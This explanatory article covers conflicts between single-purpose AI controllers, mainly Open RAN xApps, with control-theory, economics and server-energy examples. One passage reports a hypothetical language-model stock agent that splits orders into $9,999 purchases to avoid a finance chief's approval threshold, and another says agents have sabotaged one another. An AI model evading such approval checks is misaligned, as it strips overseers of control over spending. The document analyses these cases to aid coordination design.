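# Single-purpose AI systems with conflicting goals: how the conflicts arise and how they are coordinated

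## Single-purpose AI systems and the settings they share

A single-purpose AI system improves one measure or does one task, without regard to the goals of other systems. Many organisations now run several of them side by side. A factory might use one to raise output and another to cut its electricity bill, and a farm might take fertiliser advice from one and emissions advice from another. These systems usually come from separate teams or suppliers but act on the same machines, fields or networks, so one can undo another's work even when both work as intended.

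Two applications that control a mobile network can conflict by changing the same setting. A base station divides its radio capacity into units called physical resource blocks, and a group of users with more blocks can receive more data. In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran two control applications on a test network with 50 blocks. One raised throughput (the rate at which data reaches users) for broadband customers, and the other saved energy. Both set the number of blocks those customers received. Alone, the throughput application delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second, and the energy application held the number down to about 5 blocks. When the two ran together, one raised the number and the other lowered it, so the allocation swung back and forth and throughput fell by about half.

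### The loop and its terms

Both applications run the same kind of loop. The system measures the state of the thing it controls, compares the measurement with its objective, changes a setting, and measures again. Cruise control, for example, measures a car's speed and adjusts its fuel flow. The encyclopedia entry *Control Structure Selection* describes the general form that control engineers use, in which a controller computes new settings from measurements to keep actual values close to the desired ones despite outside disturbances.

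An *objective* is the quantity a system tries to raise, lower or hold within a range. A *control parameter* is a setting the system can change, such as transmit power, fertiliser rate or line speed. An *indicator* is a measured result the system uses to evaluate its success, known in telecoms as a KPI (key performance indicator) or KPM (key performance measurement). For the throughput application, the objective is fast downloads, the control parameter is the number of blocks, and the indicator is the measured megabits per second.

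Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, put the whole arrangement into one line:

k(t+1) = f(p(t), w(t))

Here p(t) is the list of all control parameters at time t, w(t) is everything that no application controls, such as customer traffic and radio conditions, and k(t+1) is the list of resulting indicators. Each application sets only some entries of p and monitors only some entries of k. But the function f takes all of p as input, so an indicator that one application monitors may depend on settings that another changes. A loop that doesn't account for other applications treats their actions as outside disturbances, like bursts of traffic. No single application has the operator's objective of keeping every indicator at or above its promised level.

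Two objectives need not oppose each other everywhere. *Control Structure Selection* uses the example of a drive between two cities. A driver who wants only to save time goes as fast as the law or the engine allows. A driver who wants only to save fuel avoids top speed but also avoids crawling, because both waste fuel. Suppose the trip is 100 km long and the car behaves as follows (the figures are invented for illustration):

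| Speed | Time | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 2 h 30 min | 6.0 litres |
| 60 km/h | 1 h 40 min | 5.0 litres |
| 80 km/h | 1 h 15 min | 5.6 litres |
| 100 km/h | 1 h | 6.8 litres |

Driving at 60 is faster and uses less fuel than driving at 40, so nobody should drive at 40. Among 60, 80 and 100, going faster always uses more fuel. These three outcomes form the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. A system that minimises time picks 100, and a system that minimises fuel picks 60. Neither would pick 80, which may well be what the car's owner wants. The best of the three speeds depends on how much fuel the owner would burn to save an hour.

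Transmit power in a mobile network involves a similar trade-off. Higher power improves signal quality and coverage, while lower power saves energy and reduces interference with neighbouring cells. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, argue that when two applications pursue these opposing goals, obeying only one sacrifices the other's goal. They add that a fixed compromise is also inadequate, because network conditions and the operator's priorities change.

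### Why organisations build them separately

Nobody builds a single system with all the goals in it, partly because different parts of an organisation buy their own systems. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) observe that business units automate their own domains independently and replace existing processes a piece at a time. The personnel department gets an agent that processes new hires, the IT department gets one that grants computer access, and finance gets one that sets up payroll. Suppliers specialise too. Brach del Prever and colleagues note that in mobile networks several vendors publish applications that each has trained by itself, so the applications can't always be trained jointly.

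Engineers also had good reasons to use small controllers long before the current wave of AI. *Control Structure Selection* acknowledges that in theory the best strategy is one central controller that gathers all the information at every step and computes the best changes. Most plants don't use one. Simple structures, in which each block handles only a few variables, usually perform acceptably and take far less effort to model and tune. Narrow controllers also spare designers from deciding what an extra margin of stability is worth in dollars, which they would have to do to combine profit and stability in a central controller's single cost function. In *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, Skogestad (2023) defends decomposition against the view that every control problem can be solved by model predictive control, which repeatedly uses a model of the plant to work out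 the best next moves. Skogestad argues that engineers can control complex processes with simple elements and only limited information about the process.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* uses the example of a safe to show how much work splitting a problem into parts can save. The safe has 10 dials with 100 positions each. If a burglar learns nothing until all ten are right, he must try, on average, half of the 100^10 (or 10^20) combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, he needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 altogether. Like the click, a narrow indicator lets a developer test one part and know whether it works.

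The savings from modularity depend on the settings being independent. Simon called most real systems "nearly decomposable", meaning that their subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. The case for modularity relies on these interactions being weak, but they still cause conflicts.

The remaining reason is scale. Wadud and colleagues count more than 2,000 control parameters in a single modern cell. Even if each had only two possible values, the number of combinations would have more than 600 digits. Brach del Prever and colleagues conclude that one algorithm cannot feasibly control thousands of network functions in real time. The number of combinations probably overstates the difficulty, since no serious optimiser tries them all. The lack of a good model is the harder obstacle. Indicators seldom depend on a single parameter, and Wadud and colleagues point out that a small change in power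 control may cause handovers between cells to fail seconds later. A central controller would have to know such links in advance.

Separate systems are not always the better choice. *Control Structure Selection* also warns that collections of simple controllers quickly become hard for anyone but the engineer who designed them to understand, and that engineers often prefer a central, model-based design because it is more systematic and easier to modify. A chemical plant also differs from the organisations discussed here in that one team decides how to divide the work and which controller gets which valve. The process-control record is therefore good evidence for modularity that somebody designed, but much weaker evidence for the kind a company ends up with after several departments have each bought a product.

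### Open RAN

The most detailed measurements of such conflicts come from Open RAN, a way of building the radio access network, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator's systems by radio. Traditional equipment came as a package from one manufacturer. Open RAN splits it into components with standard interfaces, so operators can combine parts from several vendors and let intelligent controllers optimise them (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding O-RAN*). The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of operators, vendors and academic partners, writes the specifications. Open RAN has two controllers, which run apps much as a phone does. The near-real-time controller hosts xApps, which adjust the network on timescales between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The non-real-time controller hosts rApps, which work more slowly. O-RAN SC's *O-RAN Architecture Overview* defines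 an xApp as an independent software plug-in that lets third parties extend the network's functions. The throughput and energy applications described at the start are xApps.

This design makes conflicts likely. The O-RAN Alliance's *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024) includes its first technical report on conflict mitigation between xApps, and the Alliance sorts conflicts into direct, indirect and implicit ones. The problem was still open in 2026, when *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) and *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) proposed new ways to decide which conflicts need a response. In RCR Wireless News' *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum (Reader Forum)* (2026), the market-research firm SNS Telecom & Research projects that annual spending on these controller platforms and their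 applications will grow by 40% a year through 2030. Blackman (2026), however, describes a shift in emphasis from supplier diversity towards standard interfaces in *Tuesday (telco diary)*, as operators weigh the cost of integration. An operator that buys everything from one supplier can at least ask that supplier to make the applications work together.

Open RAN is attractive for research because an experimenter can run an application alone, run it again beside another, and log the settings and indicators both times. Few farms or offices allow that. However, Wadud and colleagues explain that most xApps are not open source and that safety and reliability rules restrict experiments on live networks. Most of the numbers therefore come from emulators, simulators and small testbeds.

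### Optimisers, learned controllers and language-model agents

These systems differ considerably in how they choose actions, which affects how easily people can foresee a conflict.

In a conventional optimiser, an engineer writes the objective down as a formula. For a process plant, *Control Structure Selection* gives a typical cost to minimise, which is the cost of feed plus the cost of energy minus the value of the products. Anyone can compare such a formula with a neighbouring system's and see any conflict between them. They can also see what the formula omits. This one does not include emissions, so the optimiser will not account for them unless someone adds a price or a limit.

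The developer of a learned controller chooses a reward, and training adjusts the controller until its actions score well. Even if the reward is a simple formula, a person usually cannot read the rule that training produces, so developers have to run the controller to find out what it does. Brach del Prever and colleagues do this in a sandbox, under many traffic and radio conditions, before an application is used on a working network.

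Language-model agents are the newest kind. Reid and colleagues describe them as a large language model with software around it that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Many repeat the same loop of planning, acting and observing. The underlying model is general, so such an agent is single-purpose only because someone gave it a narrow job. Its objective is written in ordinary language, and nobody has a complete list of its control parameters. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical retail example in which one agent keeps products in stock while another minimises the cash tied up in inventory. When the cash agent begins requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999, which a conventional stock optimiser could not do.

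In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) describe traditional software agents as controllable but limited, whereas agents built on language models always produce some decision and occasionally a harmful one. In their example, an agent asked to book flights to a conference books sensibly one time, but the next time it books the return for the morning of the conference's last day because that flight is on sale. Better models should make such bookings rarer, but an engineer who combines several components wants a guarantee of what each will do, and good average performance does not provide one.

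### Faults that are not conflicts of goals

When several systems together produce a bad result, the cause is often an error in one of them rather than a conflict between their goals. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units when the true figure is 10,500. Other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory and book lorries for far more goods than customers want. The correct figure would have served every agent's goal, so the remedy is to correct the forecasting agent or check its output.

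Other failures come from tools that cannot exchange data, or that exchange it but interpret it differently. In another of their examples, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. The agent that writes public announcements interprets the word as "repaired" and tells residents to resume normal use, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. The blackout benefited neither agent and happened because they lacked a shared vocabulary.

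A real conflict differs from these cases because it would persist even if every system had accurate data, understood the others' messages and worked exactly as specified. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical example in which competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, restaurants' own systems overbook in response, and diners find empty tables in restaurants that are officially full. Every system pursues its objective flawlessly. The stock and cash agents are also in real conflict, since extra stock ties up cash however well the two communicate.

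Some apparent conflicts fail the test. Reid and colleagues also describe a retailer whose inventory agent orders a mass of games consoles to meet a surge in demand, just as its pricing agent raises the price by 250% and eliminates that demand. The inventory agent based its order on the old price and would have ordered far fewer consoles had it received the new one. A data link between the agents would probably have prevented most of the loss, whereas the stock and cash agents need someone to decide how much cash the company will tie up to keep its shelves full.

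## When separate goals conflict and when they only seem to

Some pairs of systems, like the retailer's stock and cash agents, have goals that actually conflict. Others issue opposing commands even though some result would meet both goals. To tell these cases apart, an operator needs to know how each system's actions affect the other and which results would meet each goal.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflict

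The O-RAN Alliance's three classes of conflict describe the path by which one system affects another. Wadud and colleagues illustrate them with applications on a mobile network. Each path is a chain from a system through a control parameter to an indicator:

| Conflict | One system | The other system |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | handover application → transmit power → signal quality | coverage application → transmit power → signal quality |
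| Indirect | coverage application → antenna tilt → dropped calls | handover application → handover settings → dropped calls |
| Implicit | load-balancing application → cell offset → phones move to neighbouring cells → failed handovers | energy application → neighbouring cells' transmit power → weak signal → failed handovers |

In a *direct conflict*, two systems set the same control parameter. In a mobile network, for example, a handover application keeps calls from dropping as phones move between cells, and a coverage application manages the network's reach and capacity. Both set transmit power, so one can undo the other's change.

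In an *indirect conflict*, the systems set different parameters that observably affect the same indicator or each other. For example, only the coverage application tilts the antennas, but the tilt changes how many calls drop, and the handover application is responsible for limiting dropped calls.

An *implicit conflict* arises from a dependency that nobody had recorded or can readily observe. For example, a load-balancing application detects a crowded cell and changes an offset to shift phones to the neighbouring cells. Meanwhile, an energy-saving application lowers the transmit power of those cells. The phones arrive in cells with a weak signal, and more handovers fail.

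Wadud and colleagues complain that the Alliance's definitions don't clearly explain the difference between indirect and implicit conflict, and researchers draw the line in different places. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, represent the network as a graph, with arrows from applications to parameters and from parameters to indicators. They call a conflict indirect when two parameters point to the same indicator, and implicit when one parameter points to another. In their example of an implicit conflict, one application changes a cell's bandwidth, which alters the number of resource blocks that a second application shares among groups of customers. Engineers know that link well, so the conflict would be indirect under a definition that reserves "implicit" for hidden dependencies. Under the graph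 definition, the load-balancing case would probably be indirect too, since the offset and the transmit power both affect failed handovers.

Whether anyone has recorded the link should matter more to an operator than the shape of the graph. Sharma and colleagues explain that direct conflicts are fairly easy to find because configuration data show which parameters the applications share. Finding indirect and implicit conflicts requires knowing how parameters affect indicators. Once someone finds and records a hidden link, the implicit conflict becomes an indirect one.

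All three classes describe how systems interact, but interacting systems can have compatible goals. Whether their goals conflict depends on each system's criteria for success.

### Missing costs and stand-in indicators

In the early 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied this problem in departments of people. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts usually adopted "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". His colleague Roland McKean expanded the argument in a lecture, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953), which defined sub-optimisation as choosing among a relatively narrow list of options at any level of an organisation below the highest. He did not think organisations could avoid it, because top managers cannot compare every option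 at once. But a department can become more efficient by its own test while the firm makes less profit.

One cause of conflict is a cost that falls on somebody else. McKean described a delivery department that looks for the cheapest way to get machine parts to customers within 48 hours. Suppose its own trucks would cost it $90,000 a year and rail would cost $100,000 (the amounts are invented). If the parts go by truck, other departments must send their goods in part-filled railway wagons, at an extra cost of $25,000, while the sales department gains $5,000 from advertising on the trucks. The delivery department chooses the trucks and saves $10,000, but the firm's net cost is $110,000 instead of $100,000. McKean compared this to a factory that burns soft coal and leaves its neighbours with higher laundry bills and possibly higher doctors' bills.

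The chemical plant's optimiser is in the same position as the delivery department because its formula leaves out emissions. If a second system at the plant minimises emissions, the two will disagree over any setting that raises both profit and emissions. Part of that disagreement exists only because the optimiser's formula has no term for emissions.

Conflict can also arise because an indicator is a poor proxy for the real aim. McKean pointed out that nobody can calculate the effect of every small decision on a firm's profit, so each department uses something easier to measure. A production department may minimise the cost per unit, and a foreman may minimise the number of rejected items per month. If running the line faster spreads fixed costs over more units but also spoils more of them, the department will want a higher speed than the foreman, although both measures are meant to increase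 profit. The most profitable speed may well lie between the two, and they could find it by using profit per hour as the single measure.

An indicator may also change for reasons unrelated to the system monitoring it. McKean told a joke about a motorcycle policeman who is closing in on a speeding car when the driver accelerates. The policeman judges his own speed by the gap between them, so he concludes that his motorcycle has stopped and gets off to see what is wrong. The gap was a usable measure of his speed only while the car's speed was steady. An application that monitors throughput on a shared network can misread a drop in the same way.

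Ratios are especially misleading as goals. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017), a history of what RAND's economists called the criterion problem, recounts an example McKean published in 1964. One bombing system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another destroys 200 for $50 billion. The cheaper system destroys more targets per dollar, but McKean warned that it might only lose a war at lower cost. A farm system that maximises yield per kilogram of fertiliser has the same flaw. Each extra kilogram usually adds less yield than the one before, so the ratio is highest when the farm applies very little.

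Watts concludes from a series of historical cases that no general method exists for choosing the right criterion. The RAND work consists of arguments and worked examples, which show how these errors produce conflict but not how often. Before adding any coordination, designers can use this work to check whether two systems disagree because one formula omits a cost or uses a poor measure. If so, correcting the formula may remove much of the disagreement.

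### Too few settings for the targets

Some conflicts remain even when every objective is well chosen, because the systems have too few settings. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation* quotes Hitch as saying that economic theory was the only discipline he knew that had tried to explore how lower-level and higher-level sub-optimisation relate. One of the best-known results in economic theory concerns how the number of targets compares with the number of settings.

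In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, Tinbergen (1952) asked when a government can reach a chosen set of targets, such as a certain level of employment and a certain trade balance. Its instruments, such as tax rates, correspond to control parameters. Economists normally put the instruments into a model and calculate the results, but Tinbergen fixed the desired results and solved for the instruments.

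Suppose a model of the economy has N equations, K variables for which the government has targets, J variables for which it has none, and L instruments. An economist who predicts results knows the instruments and must find the other K + J variables, so the model has a single solution only if K + J = N. A government that has fixed its targets must find L + J unknowns, which requires L + J = N. Both conditions hold only if K = L, so the government needs one instrument for each target. With fewer instruments than targets, it generally cannot reach them all. With more, it must choose among many combinations that would work. A policymaker with enough instruments can still fail if those instruments cannot produce separate effects, as Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) explain in *The theory of economic policy*.

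Suppose a factory line running at speed s makes s units a minute, or 60s an hour, and draws 30 + 3s kilowatts. One system has a target of 600 units an hour, which requires a speed of 10. Another has a target of 54 kilowatts, which requires a speed of 8. No speed meets both targets. Now suppose 10 of the constant 30 kilowatts come from a ventilation fan fixed at level 5, and the factory makes the fan adjustable. The line then draws 20 + 3s + 2v kilowatts, where v is the fan level. A speed of 10 and a fan level of 2 meet both targets. A second speed control would not have helped, because it would have changed output and power in the same proportion as the first.

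In this factory the systems can work separately. Output depends only on speed, so the output system can set the speed first and the power system can then adjust the fan. Most settings affect several targets at once and cannot be chosen one after another like this.

Tinbergen wrote his rule for a single policymaker. Acocella and colleagues extend it to several who share a target but want different values for it. With two policymakers, if only one has enough instruments, that one gets its value and the other's actions have no effect on the shared target. If both have enough, no equilibrium exists. The target cannot have two values at once, so whatever they choose, at least one would change its choice given the other's.

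A heater and an air conditioner in one room show both results. If the heater is set to 22 degrees and the air conditioner to 19, each responds to the other by working harder. Real machines have limits, so eventually one runs at full power, and the room settles at the temperature set on the machine with capacity to spare. The theory also predicts a problem when the settings match. If both are set to 21 degrees, they can reach it with both nearly idle or both running hard, and neither machine's objective rules out the wasteful combination.

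Extra settings can therefore help a central planner, who can fix the surplus ones and solve for the rest, but they can make things worse for separate controllers. Acocella and colleagues give the example of countries that each try to choose their own trade balance. These balances sum to zero, so the last one follows from the others, and one country has to give up using its instrument. The results come from a model in which effects are linear and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target. They also weaken if using an instrument carries its own penalty, since a controller that also tries to keep its setting steady has one more target to meet.

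### Goals that fit together

Tinbergen's rule concerns exact values, but many single-purpose systems accept a range. If the factory's power system accepted anything up to 60 kilowatts, a line speed of 10 would satisfy it even with the fan fixed. *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this fact. It criticizes existing methods for treating systems as needing arbitration whenever they control the same parameter, without checking whether one result could satisfy them all.

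In the model, each system works like a thermostat. It measures an indicator at regular intervals and acts only when the value is outside its range. The range runs from r − δ to r + δ, where r is the target and δ is the tolerance. For each indicator, L is the highest of all the lower bounds and H is the lowest of all the upper bounds. The goals are *compatible* if L ≤ H for every indicator, because every system then accepts the values from L to H.

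Suppose three systems monitor throughput in megabits per second (Mbps):

| System | Target | Tolerance | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 to 40 |
| B | 42 | 5 | 37 to 47 |
| C | 36 | 4 | 32 to 40 |

The highest lower bound is 37 Mbps and the lowest upper bound is 40 Mbps, so the goals are compatible. Any throughput in that range satisfies all three systems.

Zolghadr and colleagues prove that testing the systems two at a time is enough. If all the ranges share a value, every pair does too. Conversely, suppose every pair of ranges overlaps. The highest lower bound, L, belongs to some system i, and the lowest upper bound, H, belongs to some system j. If i and j are the same system, then L ≤ H because a system's lower bound never exceeds its own upper bound. If they are different systems, then L ≤ H because their ranges overlap. The same argument works for each indicator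 separately.

Twenty systems make 190 pairs. Finding L and H directly would take fewer comparisons, but the pairwise test also identifies which two systems clash, and an operator who adds a system only has to test it against the others. The pairwise test depends on each system having a separate range for each indicator. A system that required a certain throughput per watt would accept a slanted region of throughput and power values instead of a rectangle. Three slanted strips can cross to form a triangle, where each pair overlaps at a corner but no point lies in all three.

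For two systems with the same indicator, the test reduces to one line. Let r₂ be the higher target. The ranges overlap if the bottom of the higher one does not exceed the top of the lower one:

r₂ − δ₂ ≤ r₁ + δ₁, or r₂ − r₁ ≤ δ₁ + δ₂

The goals are compatible when the targets differ by no more than the sum of the tolerances. If both tolerances equal δ, the width of the shared range is 2δ minus the distance between the targets.

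Zolghadr and colleagues base a control policy on the test. If every pair of systems passes, the systems share control of the parameter, and each request takes effect as it arrives. If any pair fails, the policy uses fixed priority, so one system's requests override the other's.

They tried the policy in a simulation of a single cell with ten stationary phones. A throughput application and an energy application both monitored the cell's total throughput, and every 100 milliseconds each could change the number of resource blocks. Both had a tolerance of 10 Mbps. The researchers placed the two targets at equal distances above and below 28 Mbps and moved them further apart, with 100 runs for each configuration. They recorded how far throughput lay outside each application's range, as a percentage of the nearest bound, and averaged this over time and over the two applications. The median results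 were:

| Distance between targets | Values both accept | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17 Mbps | at least 26.5 to 29.5 Mbps | below 0.2% |
| just under 20 Mbps | only values very close to 28 Mbps | about 5.8% |
| 25 Mbps | none | about 26% |

Two applications that controlled the same parameter but had different targets for the same indicator hardly harmed each other up to a distance of 17, even though they were in direct conflict throughout by the usual definition.

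Most of the 26% violation reflects the priority rule rather than shared control, because at a distance of 25 the policy had stopped sharing and followed only the energy application. At that distance, the energy application allowed at most 25.5 Mbps and the throughput application required at least 30.5 Mbps. If the cell had stayed at 28 Mbps, which it could deliver, the same formula would give violations of about 10% for the energy application and 8% for the throughput application, or 9% on average. This compromise would break both goals slightly, whereas priority meets one and breaks the other badly. An operator with a strict contract for one service might still prefer priority.

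### Compatible goals that no setting can reach

When the targets were just under 20 Mbps apart, the ranges still overlapped, but the violation rose to 5.8%. The applications could choose from only six block counts between 6 and 100, and none of them produced a throughput inside the narrow shared range. The goals were compatible, but no *attainable* state satisfied both. A state is attainable if the available settings and present conditions can produce it. Smaller steps between block counts might have solved the problem without changing the goals.

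Outside conditions can have the same effect. In a second test, Zolghadr and colleagues set the targets 7 Mbps apart with tolerances of 11 Mbps, so any throughput from 37 to 52 Mbps satisfied both applications. They varied the number of phones from 10 to 150, each requesting 1 Mbps. With 30 phones or fewer, total demand was at most 30 Mbps, so the cell could not reach 37 Mbps whatever the applications did, and violations were high under every policy. With 50 phones or more, the average violation was about 0.2% when the applications shared control and about 4% under fixed priority. Fixed priority did worse because it suppressed the throughput application's requests even when granting them would have left the energy application satisfied.

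A third set of simulations varied targets, tolerances and demand together. The applications' targets suited a demand of 35 Mbps, and at 30 or 40 Mbps some goals were violated even though they had passed the compatibility test. An operator therefore has to recheck whether goals are attainable as conditions change, but compatibility changes only when someone edits a target or tolerance.

The distinction matters most when systems monitor different indicators. The compatibility test compares ranges only for indicators that two systems share. The factory's two systems, one with a target of 600 units an hour and the other with a target of 54 kilowatts, share no indicator, so they would pass automatically. Yet the factory cannot meet both targets while the fan setting is fixed. Applying Tinbergen's rule reveals the conflict because the rule depends on how many settings are available and what they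 affect. Zolghadr and colleagues plan to add a model of the network so that their method can also assess whether targets are attainable.

The test also requires every system to have a range of acceptable results. A system that simply minimises or maximises something has no such range, so it conflicts with almost any system that has an opposing goal. On the 100 km drive between two cities, if the system that minimises time accepted anything up to 1 hour 20 minutes and the one that minimises fuel accepted anything up to 6 litres, 80 km/h would satisfy both. The trade-off between time and fuel would remain, but the owner would have agreed in advance to accept more than the minimum of each. Wide enough ranges can make almost any set of goals pass the test, so a pass is meaningful only if the ranges are realistic.

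The proof covers any number of systems and indicators, but the simulations covered only two systems, one indicator and one cell, with stationary phones and constant traffic. Zolghadr and colleagues leave indirect and implicit conflicts, systems that act at different speeds, and several shared parameters to later work. The test can't be run at all on a language-model agent told in ordinary language to keep costs down until someone supplies a target and a tolerance, because the instruction states neither.

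## What happens when conflicting systems act at the same time

Conflicting goals cause harm only when the systems act, and the harm depends on how each system's actions change what the others do. A shared setting may swing back and forth, or two controllers may cancel most of each other's effect. A pair of simple rules can drive a value up without limit, and language-model agents have sabotaged one another.

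### Settings that swing back and forth

The simplest pattern is the swing seen in the test network run by Brach del Prever and colleagues. Running the throughput and energy applications together halved throughput. The pair also used more blocks than the energy application did alone, so the operator lost speed without getting the full energy saving.

Each application drew a new number of blocks every 250 milliseconds from a narrow range around its own fixed average, regardless of what the network was doing. Neither was a learned controller. Brach del Prever and colleagues built them this way to make their behaviour predictable, and for this run they chose the two of their five applications whose averages were furthest apart. The allocation swung because each application kept overwriting the other's number.

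Swinging between two allocations can serve customers worse than a steady compromise would. Suppose customers are watching live video that needs 4 megabits per second, late data are useless, and each block carries 0.16 megabits per second (the figures are invented). A steady 25 blocks meets the demand exactly. An allocation that spends half its time at 5 blocks and half at 45 also averages 25, but it delivers 0.8 megabits per second in the first state and 4 in the second, an average of 2.4. The extra 20 blocks in the second state carry nothing because customers have no more data to receive.

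The damage also depends on demand. The same network served customers who needed quick responses but sent little data, about 89 kilobits per second. The applications also allocated very different numbers of blocks to these customers, but even the smaller allocation was enough to empty the queue, so the conflict hardly affected them. Brach del Prever and colleagues add that when nobody is asking for data, a throughput application would release capacity, just as an energy application does.

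A loss of half is therefore probably near the upper end of what such a pair can cause. In their summary, the researchers put the loss from conflicting goals at up to 30%. They also found a 16% loss of throughput between applications with similar goals, so having similar goals does not remove the problem.

### Controllers that weaken each other

Systems that respond to measurements can interfere without ever touching the same setting. Imagine two rooms joined by a wide doorway, each with its own heater and controller. One extra unit of heat from heater 1 warms room 1 by 1 degree and room 2 by 0.9 degrees. One extra unit from heater 2 warms room 2 by 1 degree and room 1 by 0.8 degrees. If u₁ and u₂ are the changes in the heater settings, the changes in temperature are:

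y₁ = u₁ + 0.8u₂

y₂ = 0.9u₁ + u₂

An engineer tunes controller 1 while heater 2 stays at a fixed setting, and finds that one unit of heat gives one degree. Then somebody switches on controller 2, which holds room 2 at its own target. Now one more unit from heater 1 sets off a chain of effects:

1. Room 1 warms by 1 degree and room 2 by 0.9.
2. Controller 2 turns its heater down by 0.9 units to bring room 2 back to its target.
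3. That cools room 1 by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 degrees.

Room 1 ends up only 0.28 degrees warmer, which is 28% of the effect the engineer measured for controller 1. The same calculation gives 28% for controller 2.

In 1966 the control engineer Edgar Bristol turned this comparison into a measure called the *relative gain*. It is the effect of a setting when the other controllers are off, divided by its effect when they are on and holding their own indicators at target. Here it is 1/0.28, or about 3.6. For two systems, let q be the product of the two cross-effects divided by the product of the two direct effects. Then:

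relative gain = 1 / (1 − q)

The remaining share of the effect is 1 − q, which is 0.28 in the two rooms, where q is 0.72. Warming room 1 by one degree while keeping room 2 at the same temperature takes 3.57 more units from heater 1 and 3.21 fewer from heater 2. Real heaters may reach their limits before they can change their output by that much.

The number q also shows how the conflict develops over time. Suppose the controllers take turns, and each fully corrects its own room before the other acts. Controller 1 wants one more degree. After the first round it is 0.72 degrees short, after the second 0.52, and after the tenth 0.04. Each round multiplies the remaining error by q. Other values of q give quite different behaviour:

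| q | Share of the effect left | What happens over repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| −0.72 | 172% | Overshoots, then swings that die out |
| 0 | 100% | Each controller reaches its target at once |
| 0.72 | 28% | Slow approach to the target |
| 1 | 0% | No progress at all |
| 1.2 | −20% | The error grows by a fifth each round |

The value of q is negative when system A's setting raises system B's indicator but B's setting lowers A's indicator. B's correction then adds to A's change, so A has to back off. If q were below −1, the swings would grow.

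When q = 1, the two settings change both indicators in the same proportion, as the factory's second speed control would have done. When q is above 1, each setting affects the other system's indicator more than its own, as happens when a couple's electric blanket has its two controls swapped. One person feels cold and turns up the heat, which warms the other side. The other person then turns their control down, which makes the first person even colder.

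Swapping the blanket's controls back solves the problem. Process engineers similarly use the relative gain to choose which setting each controller adjusts, preferring pairings where it is close to 1 and avoiding those where it is negative. The measure covers only the effects that remain once the system has settled, and it assumes that effects are proportional and that the other controllers hold their targets exactly. It also requires a list of settings and their effects, which nobody has for a language-model agent.

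### Two ways to save energy that used more of it

In *Integrating Adaptive Components*, Heo, Henriksson and colleagues (2007) tested two energy-saving programs on a farm of 17 web servers, using a standard online-shopping benchmark. One program switched off machines the farm did not need. The other used dynamic voltage scaling, which lowers a processor's voltage and speed so that it draws less power. Each program saved energy alone, but when combined they conflicted and energy consumption went up.

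A diagram in *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior* (2008), by the co-author Tarek Abdelzaher, shows that both programs responded to the same indicator, the time customers waited for a reply. When requests are few, the speed program can slow the processors, which makes waiting times rise. The switching program then turns on more machines. Waiting times fall, which lets the speed program slow the processors again. As this repeats, the farm can drift towards a large number of slow machines.

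Running more machines at a lower speed wastes power because each machine draws some just by being on. As an invented example, suppose each machine uses 60 watts at any speed, plus 40 watts multiplied by the cube of its speed, where full speed is 1. Four machines at full speed draw 4 × 100 = 400 watts. Eight machines at half speed can do the same amount of work, but draw 8 × 65 = 520 watts. The farm uses 30% more power even though the speed program has cut each machine's consumption by 35%.

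This conflict is indirect, and it is unusual because both programs have the same goal of saving energy while keeping waiting times acceptable. Heo and colleagues replaced the separate decisions with a joint one, which cut energy use by more than 50% when the workload was not high.

Other research on the same two mechanisms has found no such harm. *A Taxonomy and Survey of Energy-Efficient Data Centers and Cloud Computing Systems* (2010) summarises experiments by Elnozahy and colleagues in which switching machines off saved up to 42% of the energy. Adding voltage scaling coordinated across the machines saved 18% more than switching alone.

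Dai and Down (2025), in *On Combining Two Server Control Policies for Energy Efficiency*, found a smaller benefit in a mathematical model of a single server. The server could turn off, but needed time to start again, and when on it could run at either of two speeds. The cost to minimise was the average response time plus a weight multiplied by the average power. The cheapest policy changed with the load:

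| Load | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Slow speed only, turning off at quiet times |
| Low to middling | Slow speed only, always on |
| Middling to high | Both speeds, always on |
| Highest | Fast speed only, always on |

At no load did using both mechanisms cost much less than using the better one alone.

These results are consistent because the settings were chosen differently. Dai and Down optimised both mechanisms together. Since that search can always leave one mechanism unused, the best combination can never do worse than the best single mechanism. The extra energy used in the 17-server farm must therefore have come from the two programs making their decisions separately, because combining slow processors with idle machines is not inherently wasteful. The same reasoning suggests that adding a second optimiser may help little even with perfect coordination.

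### Values that run away

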